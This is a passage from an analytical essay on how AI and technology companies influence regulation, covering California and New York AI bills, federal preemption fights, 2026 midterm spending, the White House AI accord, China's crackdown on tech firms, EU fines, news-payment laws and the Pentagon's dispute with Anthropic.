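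Companies have good reason to make the argument more broadly. Oxford Political Review describes testimony to a congressional defence subcommittee by the heads of Scale AI and Palantir, a maker of data-analysis software. Both executives praised AI's value in war and stressed the threat from China, and their companies sell to the American armed forces. News coverage often presented such people primarily as experts. The AI Now Institute says that Google planned to tell a court that breaking up the company would harm national security.

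AI companies may benefit from warning about China and still be right about the threat. American arms makers gained from fear of Soviet missiles around 1960, and the missiles existed, although there were far fewer of them than many politicians claimed. It is more useful to ask whether officials would worry about China without the companies' warnings than whether the companies benefit from them.

The history of chip exports suggests that officials would have worried about competition with China even without pressure from industry. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, even though American chipmakers stood to lose a large market. Industry had some part in forming officials' views even then, since Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission that warned Congress in 2021 about falling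 behind China. But chip companies are unlikely to have asked for these controls.

The controls also show that rivalry can make a government tougher on business. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling one of its AI chips to China, which cost the company about $4.5 billion in one quarter. After months of lobbying by Nvidia, the administration agreed to let the sales resume, a reversal that is harder to explain by fear of China than the ban was.

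China is in the same race and regulates its own AI companies closely. Since August 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. This shows that a government can fear losing the race and still make companies seek permission. It doesn't prove that strict safety rules would be harmless, because China's rules are largely about political content and Reis thinks both countries put innovation ahead of governance.

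Rivalry is therefore a plausible reason for American officials to protect the industry's overall pace, but a poor reason to revoke Biden's reporting requirement, which hardly slowed anyone down and let the government see what American companies were building. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's order, and many technology investors wanted it gone. By 2026 his administration was asking the companies for early access to their models, and they were free to refuse.

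## How AI companies influence the rules that govern them

AI companies could refuse because Congress had passed no law on frontier models. State legislatures wrote the first American rules, and the companies opposed some of them, endorsed others, and sometimes took opposite sides on the same bill.

### California's veto and what followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

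OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including the removal of a planned state agency. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the bill. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In his veto message, he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

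SB 1047 applied to developers that did business in California, wherever they had their offices, so a developer could not have avoided it by moving to Texas the way a manufacturer might avoid Ohio's rules by moving to Indiana. By Fairfield's standard, OpenAI's warning was therefore largely a bluff, though Newsom may have believed it. Legislators, who had heard the same warning and depended on the same economy, passed the bill anyway.

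A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The bill left out the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the special liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

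Both bills had the same author, went to the same governor, and affected many of the same companies, but the second would cost those companies much less. Newsom signed the cheaper bill, as Lindblom would expect. However, that bill also faced less lobbying, and a panel of experts that Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended similar measures. The amendments to SB 1047 are good evidence of instrumental power. Structural power may explain the veto, but so may the lobbying or Newsom's stated objection, and the record does not show how much each mattered.

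In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029, and SB 813 sets criteria for a smaller group of state-approved auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. OpenAI supported both laws, which required little of OpenAI because neither requires developers to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) adds that an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability for harm.

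Nine days after signing, Newsom went further, ordering officials to speed up the audit laws and raising the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier companies. On 30 September he signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The California Chamber of Commerce had led the opposition to the bill, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

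California depended more on the AI boom in 2026 than in 2024, so a governor who automatically deferred to business should have become more cautious about regulating AI. Public attention probably explains the change better, as Culpepper would expect. Americans grew more worried about AI during the year, after a series of AI-enabled hacks and disputes over data centres.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide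 whether to sign.

Industry groups spent those months lobbying her. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, ran advertisements saying the bill would stifle job growth. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced it would oppose the bill's author, Alex Bores, in his campaign for Congress.

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law follows SB 53 closely. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But it keeps the 72-hour deadline, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

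Structural power explains these amendments poorly. Even the original fines were tiny for a company of Anthropic's size, and they gave nobody a reason to invest less in New York. Much like the earlier campaign by Australia's mining companies, the advertisements were meant to make voters and officials fear for jobs that the bill hardly threatened. Instrumental power explains the amendments better, because the legislature had already approved the stricter text and Hochul reopened it while the industry was lobbying her. She also had a legitimate reason to do so, since companies could comply more easily if two large states had similar rules.

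### Washington against the states

Technology companies have asked Congress for a single national standard. Federal law can override, or preempt, state law on the same subject. The companies argue that complying with fifty sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small firms. Their opponents suspect that the companies want to replace strong state laws with a weak national law or none at all.

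Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Republicans then failed to attach preemption to another unrelated bill, PYMNTS reported in *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

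In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but to let them enforce general laws against fraud and protect children and consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that David Sacks said fifty sets of rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

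In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. Their draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, frontier companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to such freezes because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

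By December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Democrats had won both houses in November and would take control in January. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her later bill with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that this was not a statute.

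States still kept legislating, and Illinois passed an AI audit law. Colorado, the main exception, replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law based on notices to consumers. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May 2026, after Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original but before any court had ruled. The lawsuits were an exercise of instrumental power and may have helped bring about the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law the day he signed it.

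The companies and the president wanted preemption, and his party controlled both houses of Congress, yet for nearly two years they failed to get it. This is a serious defeat for instrumental power. Structural power did no better in Congress. Sacks's warning about innovation and the AI race appealed to the country's dependence on the companies, but it did not persuade senators, who were also accountable for the economy. They had some reason for doubt, since the investment boom continued after SB 53 came into force in January 2026. But complying with SB 53 costs little, so its record is weak evidence of what stricter laws would do.

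### Money on both sides of the midterms

Two networks of political committees, both funded largely by the AI industry, spent more than $110 million on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wanted light national rules in place of state ones. Public First wanted stricter oversight, and its main committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

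| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Most of its candidates in riskier races lost, including a Republican senator in South Carolina on whom it spent more than $4 million. Public First helped to elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's original AI law. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, as UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports. The Democrats' success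 probably explains more of these results than either network's spending.

Bores lost his Democratic primary in June even though his supporters had spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, so his defeat is weak evidence that money decided the race. The spending against him may still have frightened other politicians. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators into keeping quiet about AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. If so, it didn't work in California, where legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills in one day that August.

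Both networks also seem to have noticed that voters disliked AI. They spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

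Both networks promoted AI, but they disagreed about who should regulate it and how strictly, and they spent against each other. An early pluralist would welcome this competition between rich groups, but anyone who wanted to stop the construction of data centres, as Bernie Sanders did, had no backer of similar size. Guardrails Alliance, a group more critical of the industry, spent a little over $1 million against each of two candidates, and both lost. Kalaitzake would say that the two large networks were fighting over which option to select within limits that neither wanted to change.

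### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. An internal team would check that these controls work, an outside auditor would check them again, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee the process. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

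The accord created no legal duty. Each company can choose its own auditor, and Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common testing method. By contrast, the draft bill from June would have required licensed auditors with full access to company records and imposed fines on companies that failed to comply. The accord does leave room for legislation, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

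The executives had personal access to the president, but it is hard to show that they used it to get a weaker agreement. Trump had favoured light regulation since his campaign. Only three weeks before the agreement, OpenAI had publicly asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, so at least one signatory had asked for more than the government gave it. On the available evidence, Trump and companies that didn't want binding rules seem to have agreed with each other, with no clear sign of either kind of power. That judgement would change if internal records showed that officials had drafted a binding version and dropped it, or that they dropped it because they feared for investment.

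### Conviction or a barrier against rivals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, and critics immediately accused him of trying to block smaller rivals. Stigler argued that firms seek regulation to keep out competitors, which is one possible explanation for OpenAI's request. A large company can afford lawyers, auditors and safety staff that a start-up cannot, so a costly rule may protect it.

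The laws that states later passed don't fit this explanation well. The main duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts most start-ups. A company could still gain an advantage over rivals of its own size. Anthropic already published a safety framework and test results before SB 53 required them, so the law required little new work from it and made less careful competitors do the same. A company that sincerely believes in safety would also want such a law, because it would otherwise lose sales to firms that spend less on testing.

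Companies may also support a mild rule to avoid a strict one. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have made audits compulsory, and supported the 2026 laws, which did not require them. A company may also endorse a law because it expects the law to pass anyway, as Hacker and Pierson warned in the case of employers and Social Security.

The best evidence that a company believes in the rules it supports is that it gives something up for them before the result is certain. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First partly meets this standard. The money helped candidates who wanted stricter rules for Anthropic, and the group lost its most expensive race. OpenAI's record is more mixed. While the company was asking for mandatory national rules, Brockman and his wife were among the largest donors to Leading the Future. They gave as individuals, and The New York Times reported that he withdrew a further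 $25 million donation in September 2026, which may reflect a change of mind or a response to the polls.

Legislators don't need to know why a company supports a rule before they vote on it. A duty to report break-ins is useful even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. Motive matters more when the company also helps write the details, such as who counts as an independent auditor or which tests protect a developer from lawsuits.

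These disagreements complicate Lindblom's thesis more than they refute it. Officials who want to please business must decide whether to please Anthropic, Meta or a trade association. They have more freedom to choose on issues where the companies disagree than on those where they agree, such as continuing to build more capable models.

### An attempt to count capture

Episodes chosen for their interest may not be typical, which is one reason to count cases systematically. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with news reports in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture in five categories, ranging from lobbying and political donations to corporate funding of research, and looked for them in 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that the researchers and their colleagues had selected for being about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports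 from periods around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025 and around the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

They found 249 instances, and all but 11 of the articles contained at least one. Almost half the articles also contained an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation. Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

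These figures don't show how common capture is. The researchers' choice of articles greatly affected the results, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the collected articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or test whether any mechanism changed a rule. Their definition of capture is also very broad. It includes breaking copyright law and exaggerating what a product can do, neither of which requires influencing an official. It also includes "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without doing much about it. Ethics washing certainly happens, but including it means that a researcher who distrusts the industry could count a company's support for a law as capture, as well as its opposition.

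The study is least informative about structural power. It counted economic coercion of a government only where a company made an explicit threat. The researchers removed that label from an article about the French developer Mistral seeking closer ties with the German government, because the article described no threat. Requiring an explicit threat makes the labels more consistent, but it leaves out governments' unspoken dependence on business, which Lindblom considered most important. If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he expected companies to leave, the study would not have counted this as coercion unless a company had threatened to do so.

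### Whether fear of capture favours less regulation

Some writers argue that, because of the danger of capture, governments should regulate AI less or leave more of the work to private bodies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who rush to protect the public may expose it to capture, because even asking a company the right questions takes technical knowledge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central regulator partly because of the risk of capture. It proposes that private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. *Both eyes open* (2023) suggests that a market with many private regulators would resist capture better than a single public regulator,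 though its model of such a market did not include capture.

Private regulators can be captured too. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Competition made this worse, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from working where a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, but auditors under any such rule would still want to be hired again.

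Capture can also mean having no rules at all, if that is what the companies wanted. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. The paper recommends building technical expertise inside government. Private governance would need this expertise too, because officials who can't judge an AI model will also struggle to judge its auditors.

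## When states overrule technology firms

Since 2020 governments have stopped one technology company from selling shares, taken another's app off the market and barred a third from military work. These are among the best cases against Lindblom, but some are much stronger evidence than others. The strongest evidence would be a policy that officials kept even though it put investment across a whole industry at risk, because a government can punish one firm while reassuring the rest. A case is weaker if the government sided with the company's rivals, since it was still serving business, or silenced a critic, since it was serving itself. A fine also proves little if the company pays it from a few days' revenue and carries on as before.

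### China's campaign, 2020 to 2022

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality, and criticised the country's financial regulators. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to sell at least $34 billion of shares, which would have been the largest public offering in history. On 2 November regulators summoned him and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 per cent of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant had been funding about 2 per cent. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

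In April 2021 China's competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June. Within days, regulators opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove its main app, though existing users could keep it. Didi left the New York exchange a year later, after its shares had fallen by more than 80%, and then paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. In July 2021 the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring firms, dismissed 60,000 people that year.

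Chinese technology shares lost well over $1 trillion in value. Alibaba alone fell from about $850 billion in October 2020 to about $170 billion two years later. Investors sold much more out of fear of what the government might do next than because of the fine, which was 4 per cent of Alibaba's domestic sales in 2019, or about two weeks' worth. Alibaba's shares rose on the trading day after the fine was announced because investors thought the worst was over.

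It is hard to say whom the campaign served. Regulators had good reason to worry about Ant, which bore so little of the risk on its own loans. Merchants and Alibaba's rivals gained when Alibaba had to let merchants sell elsewhere. But the exchange suspended Ant's listing ten days after Ma's speech, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that President Xi Jinping had personally made the decision. He probably wanted both to make lending safer and to show entrepreneurs who was in charge.

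### Did the market punish Beijing?

Lindblom's thesis concerns polyarchies, and China has no elections that could remove its leaders, so the campaign can't refute his premise about voters. But it does count against the broader claim that any government which relies on private investment has to treat investors carefully. The Chinese government itself estimated that private firms supplied about 80 per cent of urban jobs, yet it went on frightening their investors for well over a year.

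The Chinese government then softened its approach to technology companies. In March 2022 Vice-Premier Liu He promised policies that would help the markets. That December, China's leaders said they would support platform companies in creating jobs and competing abroad. Didi's app returned to app stores in January 2023. In July regulators fined Ant about $1 billion and said they had dealt with most of the problems they had found. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Jack Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders.

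This looks like the punishment Lindblom described, and it fits Block's version of the argument, in which even unelected rulers need jobs and tax revenue. China's economy grew by 3 per cent in 2022, against a target of about 5.5 per cent, and urban youth unemployment was nearly 20 per cent that July. However, Shanghai's two-month lockdown that spring and failures among property developers would have slowed the economy even if Ma had never given his speech. The government also kept much of what it had gained, including tighter rules on lending and data and the ban on for-profit tutoring. It mostly changed its tone and stopped adding restrictions.

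A smaller episode is better evidence because no lockdown or new property crash coincided with it. On 22 December 2023, China's video game regulator published draft rules to limit how much players spend. Tencent and NetEase, the country's two largest games companies, lost nearly $80 billion in market value that day. Within two weeks Reuters reported that the official responsible had lost his post, and in January the draft disappeared from the regulator's website. Investors had each reacted on their own to a single proposal, and the government dropped it. The economy was weak by then, and a government that had ignored much larger losses in 2021 may have felt unable to ignore these.

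### European fines and American pressure

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses have to go through them to reach customers. In April 2025 the European Commission issued its first fines under the Act. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between accepting tracking for advertising and paying for a subscription.

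Each fine came to roughly half a day of the company's revenue. The Commission could have fined each company up to 10 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue, or about $39 billion for Apple. The Commission had more success in changing their conduct. In June Apple let European developers link to outside offers, though it charged new fees for this and appealed. Meta later agreed to offer a version of its services with less personalised advertising from January 2026. Both companies wanted to keep selling to 450 million Europeans, which is the firm's side of the mutual dependence Culpepper described.

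These cases are weak evidence against Lindblom's central claim. The rules gave Apple and Meta no strong reason to cut jobs or investment in Europe, where they employ few people for their size. The Commission also overruled these two foreign companies partly on behalf of other businesses that stood to gain, many of them European, such as app developers and media companies.

The greater danger to Europe came from Washington. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries that imposed fines or digital taxes on American technology companies. The White House called the April fines "a novel form of economic extortion". In August Trump threatened such countries with tariffs and limits on their purchases of American chips. This kind of punishment is deliberate, and companies can lobby for it, so it extends their instrumental power across borders. It worked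 on Canada, which dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU kept its law, but when its officials decide how much to fine Apple, they now have to consider the reaction of European carmakers, who would pay for the tariffs.

### Paying for news

Australia and Canada tried to make Google and Meta pay publishers for the news that appears on their services. Meta, still called Facebook during the Australian dispute, responded in both countries by removing news.

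| | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Law passed | February 2021 | June 2023 |
| Meta's response | Blocked news for about a week, before the final vote | Blocked news from August 2023, after the vote |
| Government's response | Amended the bill | Kept the law and reached a settlement with Google |
| Payments | Google and Meta, reportedly more than A$200 million a year in total | Google, C$100 million a year; Meta, nothing |
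| Later | Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals | Meta's block was still in place two years later |

The Australian amendments required the government to consider any deals a platform had already made before applying the law to it. Google and Meta signed enough deals that the government never applied the law to either of them. The deals paid publishers and let the companies avoid having an arbitrator set the price. In Canada, Meta removed news after the law had passed, so the removal could not influence the vote. By then, Meta had decided that news was not worth paying for. It said that news made up less than 3 per cent of what Canadians saw in their Facebook feeds.

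Google had more to lose. In January 2021 it threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, but a search engine is much less useful without news, and Microsoft was offering to take Google's place. Google paid in both countries. The credibility of a company's threat to withdraw a service, like that of a threat to close a mine, therefore depends on what the company would lose by carrying it out.

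Neither dispute put much investment at risk, and both laws served an older industry. News publishers, led in Australia by Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, had lost their advertising to Google and Meta and wanted some of it back. Mostly, two rich groups were fighting each other, and each won something. But Meta withheld a service that people used every day, and Lindblom's argument doesn't cover that kind of pressure.

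### When users take the company's side

Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, call this kind of influence platform power. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Uber have it because large numbers of people get goods, information or services through them. Politicians hesitate to regulate these companies because they expect users to be angry at losing something convenient. As with Lindblom's automatic punishment, the company need not ask for anything. But here politicians fear angry users more than lost investment, since Google and Facebook employ relatively few people and nobody expects them to stop developing their services over a new rule.

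Culpepper and Thelen contrast these companies with an electricity supplier. Its customers also depend on it, but they worry that it will overcharge them, so they want the state to control it. People who get free searches and cheap rides tend to see the regulator as the threat. A company can also organise its users to oppose regulation. An interview with Thelen on the political science site Good Authority describes Google using its own services to lobby Australians against the news law.

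In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to limit the number of Uber cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed users how long they would wait under the limit, and the city dropped the proposal. Three years later the city council passed a limit, after several taxi drivers had killed themselves and the public had heard a good deal about drivers' debts and low pay. This change fits Culpepper and Thelen's view that platform power weakens when the company's interests visibly diverge from its users', or when an issue makes people think as citizens instead of consumers.

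National governments hesitate as well. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in his first term, repeatedly postponed enforcement. He was also negotiating with China over a sale, so the app's large number of users was only one of his reasons.

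If voters like a service and politicians leave it alone, that may simply be democracy working rather than the company exercising power. Culpepper and Thelen concede that platform companies mostly fail the usual test of structural power, which is whether business got its way against substantial opposition. They answer that users can become locked in, and that politicians then avoid even discussing rules that might disturb them. Bachrach and Baratz raised the same problem about New Haven, and such avoidance is just as hard to prove here. A useful sign would be that users say they want stricter rules but their representatives never propose any.

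Italy's suspension of ChatGPT shows what a regulator can do before many people depend on a service. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much of this data to train its models and did not check whether users were children. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the same day. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order excessive, but the authority was independent of the government and did not answer to voters for economic growth.

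The service returned on 28 April. OpenAI had published more about how it used people's data, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It continued to train models on text from the web. In December 2024 the authority fined it €15 million, and OpenAI appealed.

ChatGPT was four months old at the time of the order, and OpenAI had little investment in Italy to withdraw. By October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users worldwide, many of whom used ChatGPT at work. A regulator who suspended it now would hear from far more users. But a user who loses one chatbot can open another within a minute, so an AI company should have less platform power than Facebook, which people can't easily leave while their friends are still on it.

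### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give way. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use emergency powers and, on 3 March, declared the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and could forbid other contractors to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

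Two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges accepted evidence that researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions it would not answer, and that Anthropic had called a possible operation a breach of its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate in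 battle.

The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The California court found that he had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The appeals court found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that advises contractors, criticises the appeals court. It points out that the Pentagon kept using Claude after calling it a danger, and warns that a government could use the same reasoning to treat almost any disfavoured supplier as a risk. Continued use weakens the claim of urgency, though an army needs time to replace software.

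On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

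The dispute is strong evidence against the idea that a state must defer to a company whose technology it needs. Hegseth excluded Claude even though it was already running in classified systems. But his department had contracts with three other labs, so he could drop Anthropic without risking a lead over China.

The Pentagon did not get what it wanted either, since Anthropic kept its limits. The company said the exclusion had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* stresses that this figure is the company's own estimate, not one set by a court. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly all year, and in November investors bought a record amount of its shares. The government could hurt Anthropic but could not make it supply a model on the Pentagon's terms, and both sides could manage without a deal.

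### The Texas pause

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had welcomed data centres for years, but on 3 August 2026 he stopped new ones from connecting to the state's power grid until officials had audited them. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports that companies had asked to connect projects that would use an estimated 474 gigawatts. That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid had met by 2025. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that in September he told officials to audit the centres' water use and told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. He also wanted data centres, rather than households, to pay for all the electrical equipment the centres needed.

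Unlike the Pentagon's action, this policy stopped investment across an industry, which is what Lindblom thought officials would be most reluctant to do. Abbott was seeking re-election, and people of both parties were fighting data centres near their homes over heavy water use and the risk of higher bills. In Culpepper and Thelen's terms they were acting as citizens rather than consumers, although many of them must also have used chatbots. The same voters would have resisted a ban on ChatGPT far more.

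The pause was milder than it sounded. Cobler (2026) reports in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that industry leaders praised the audit and policy experts doubted it would slow construction much. Established companies probably stood to gain, because an audit could remove speculative projects that were ahead of theirs in the queue. In October campaigners discovered that the environmental regulator was still approving some construction permits. The regulator then suspended them and switched to paper applications.

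On 3 November Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed stricter laws. Later that month Abbott's office told the environmental regulator that the grid operator had finished collecting information about effects on local communities, and the regulator resumed reviewing permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The grid operator had not yet published its findings, which it planned to present on 10 December. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

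The order had always been temporary, so the resumption may have had nothing to do with the election. But it is also consistent with officials wanting the investment and holding back for fear of voters. Hinojosa's decisions after she takes office in January will provide a better test. If she imposes a long moratorium, she will risk losing the companies to other states. State governments avoided that risk before 1929, though data centres provide fewer permanent jobs than the factories those states feared losing.

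### Investigators with new powers

On 30 September 2026, a day after the White House and the AI companies announced their voluntary accord, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating those companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before the subpoenas. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety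 probe*.

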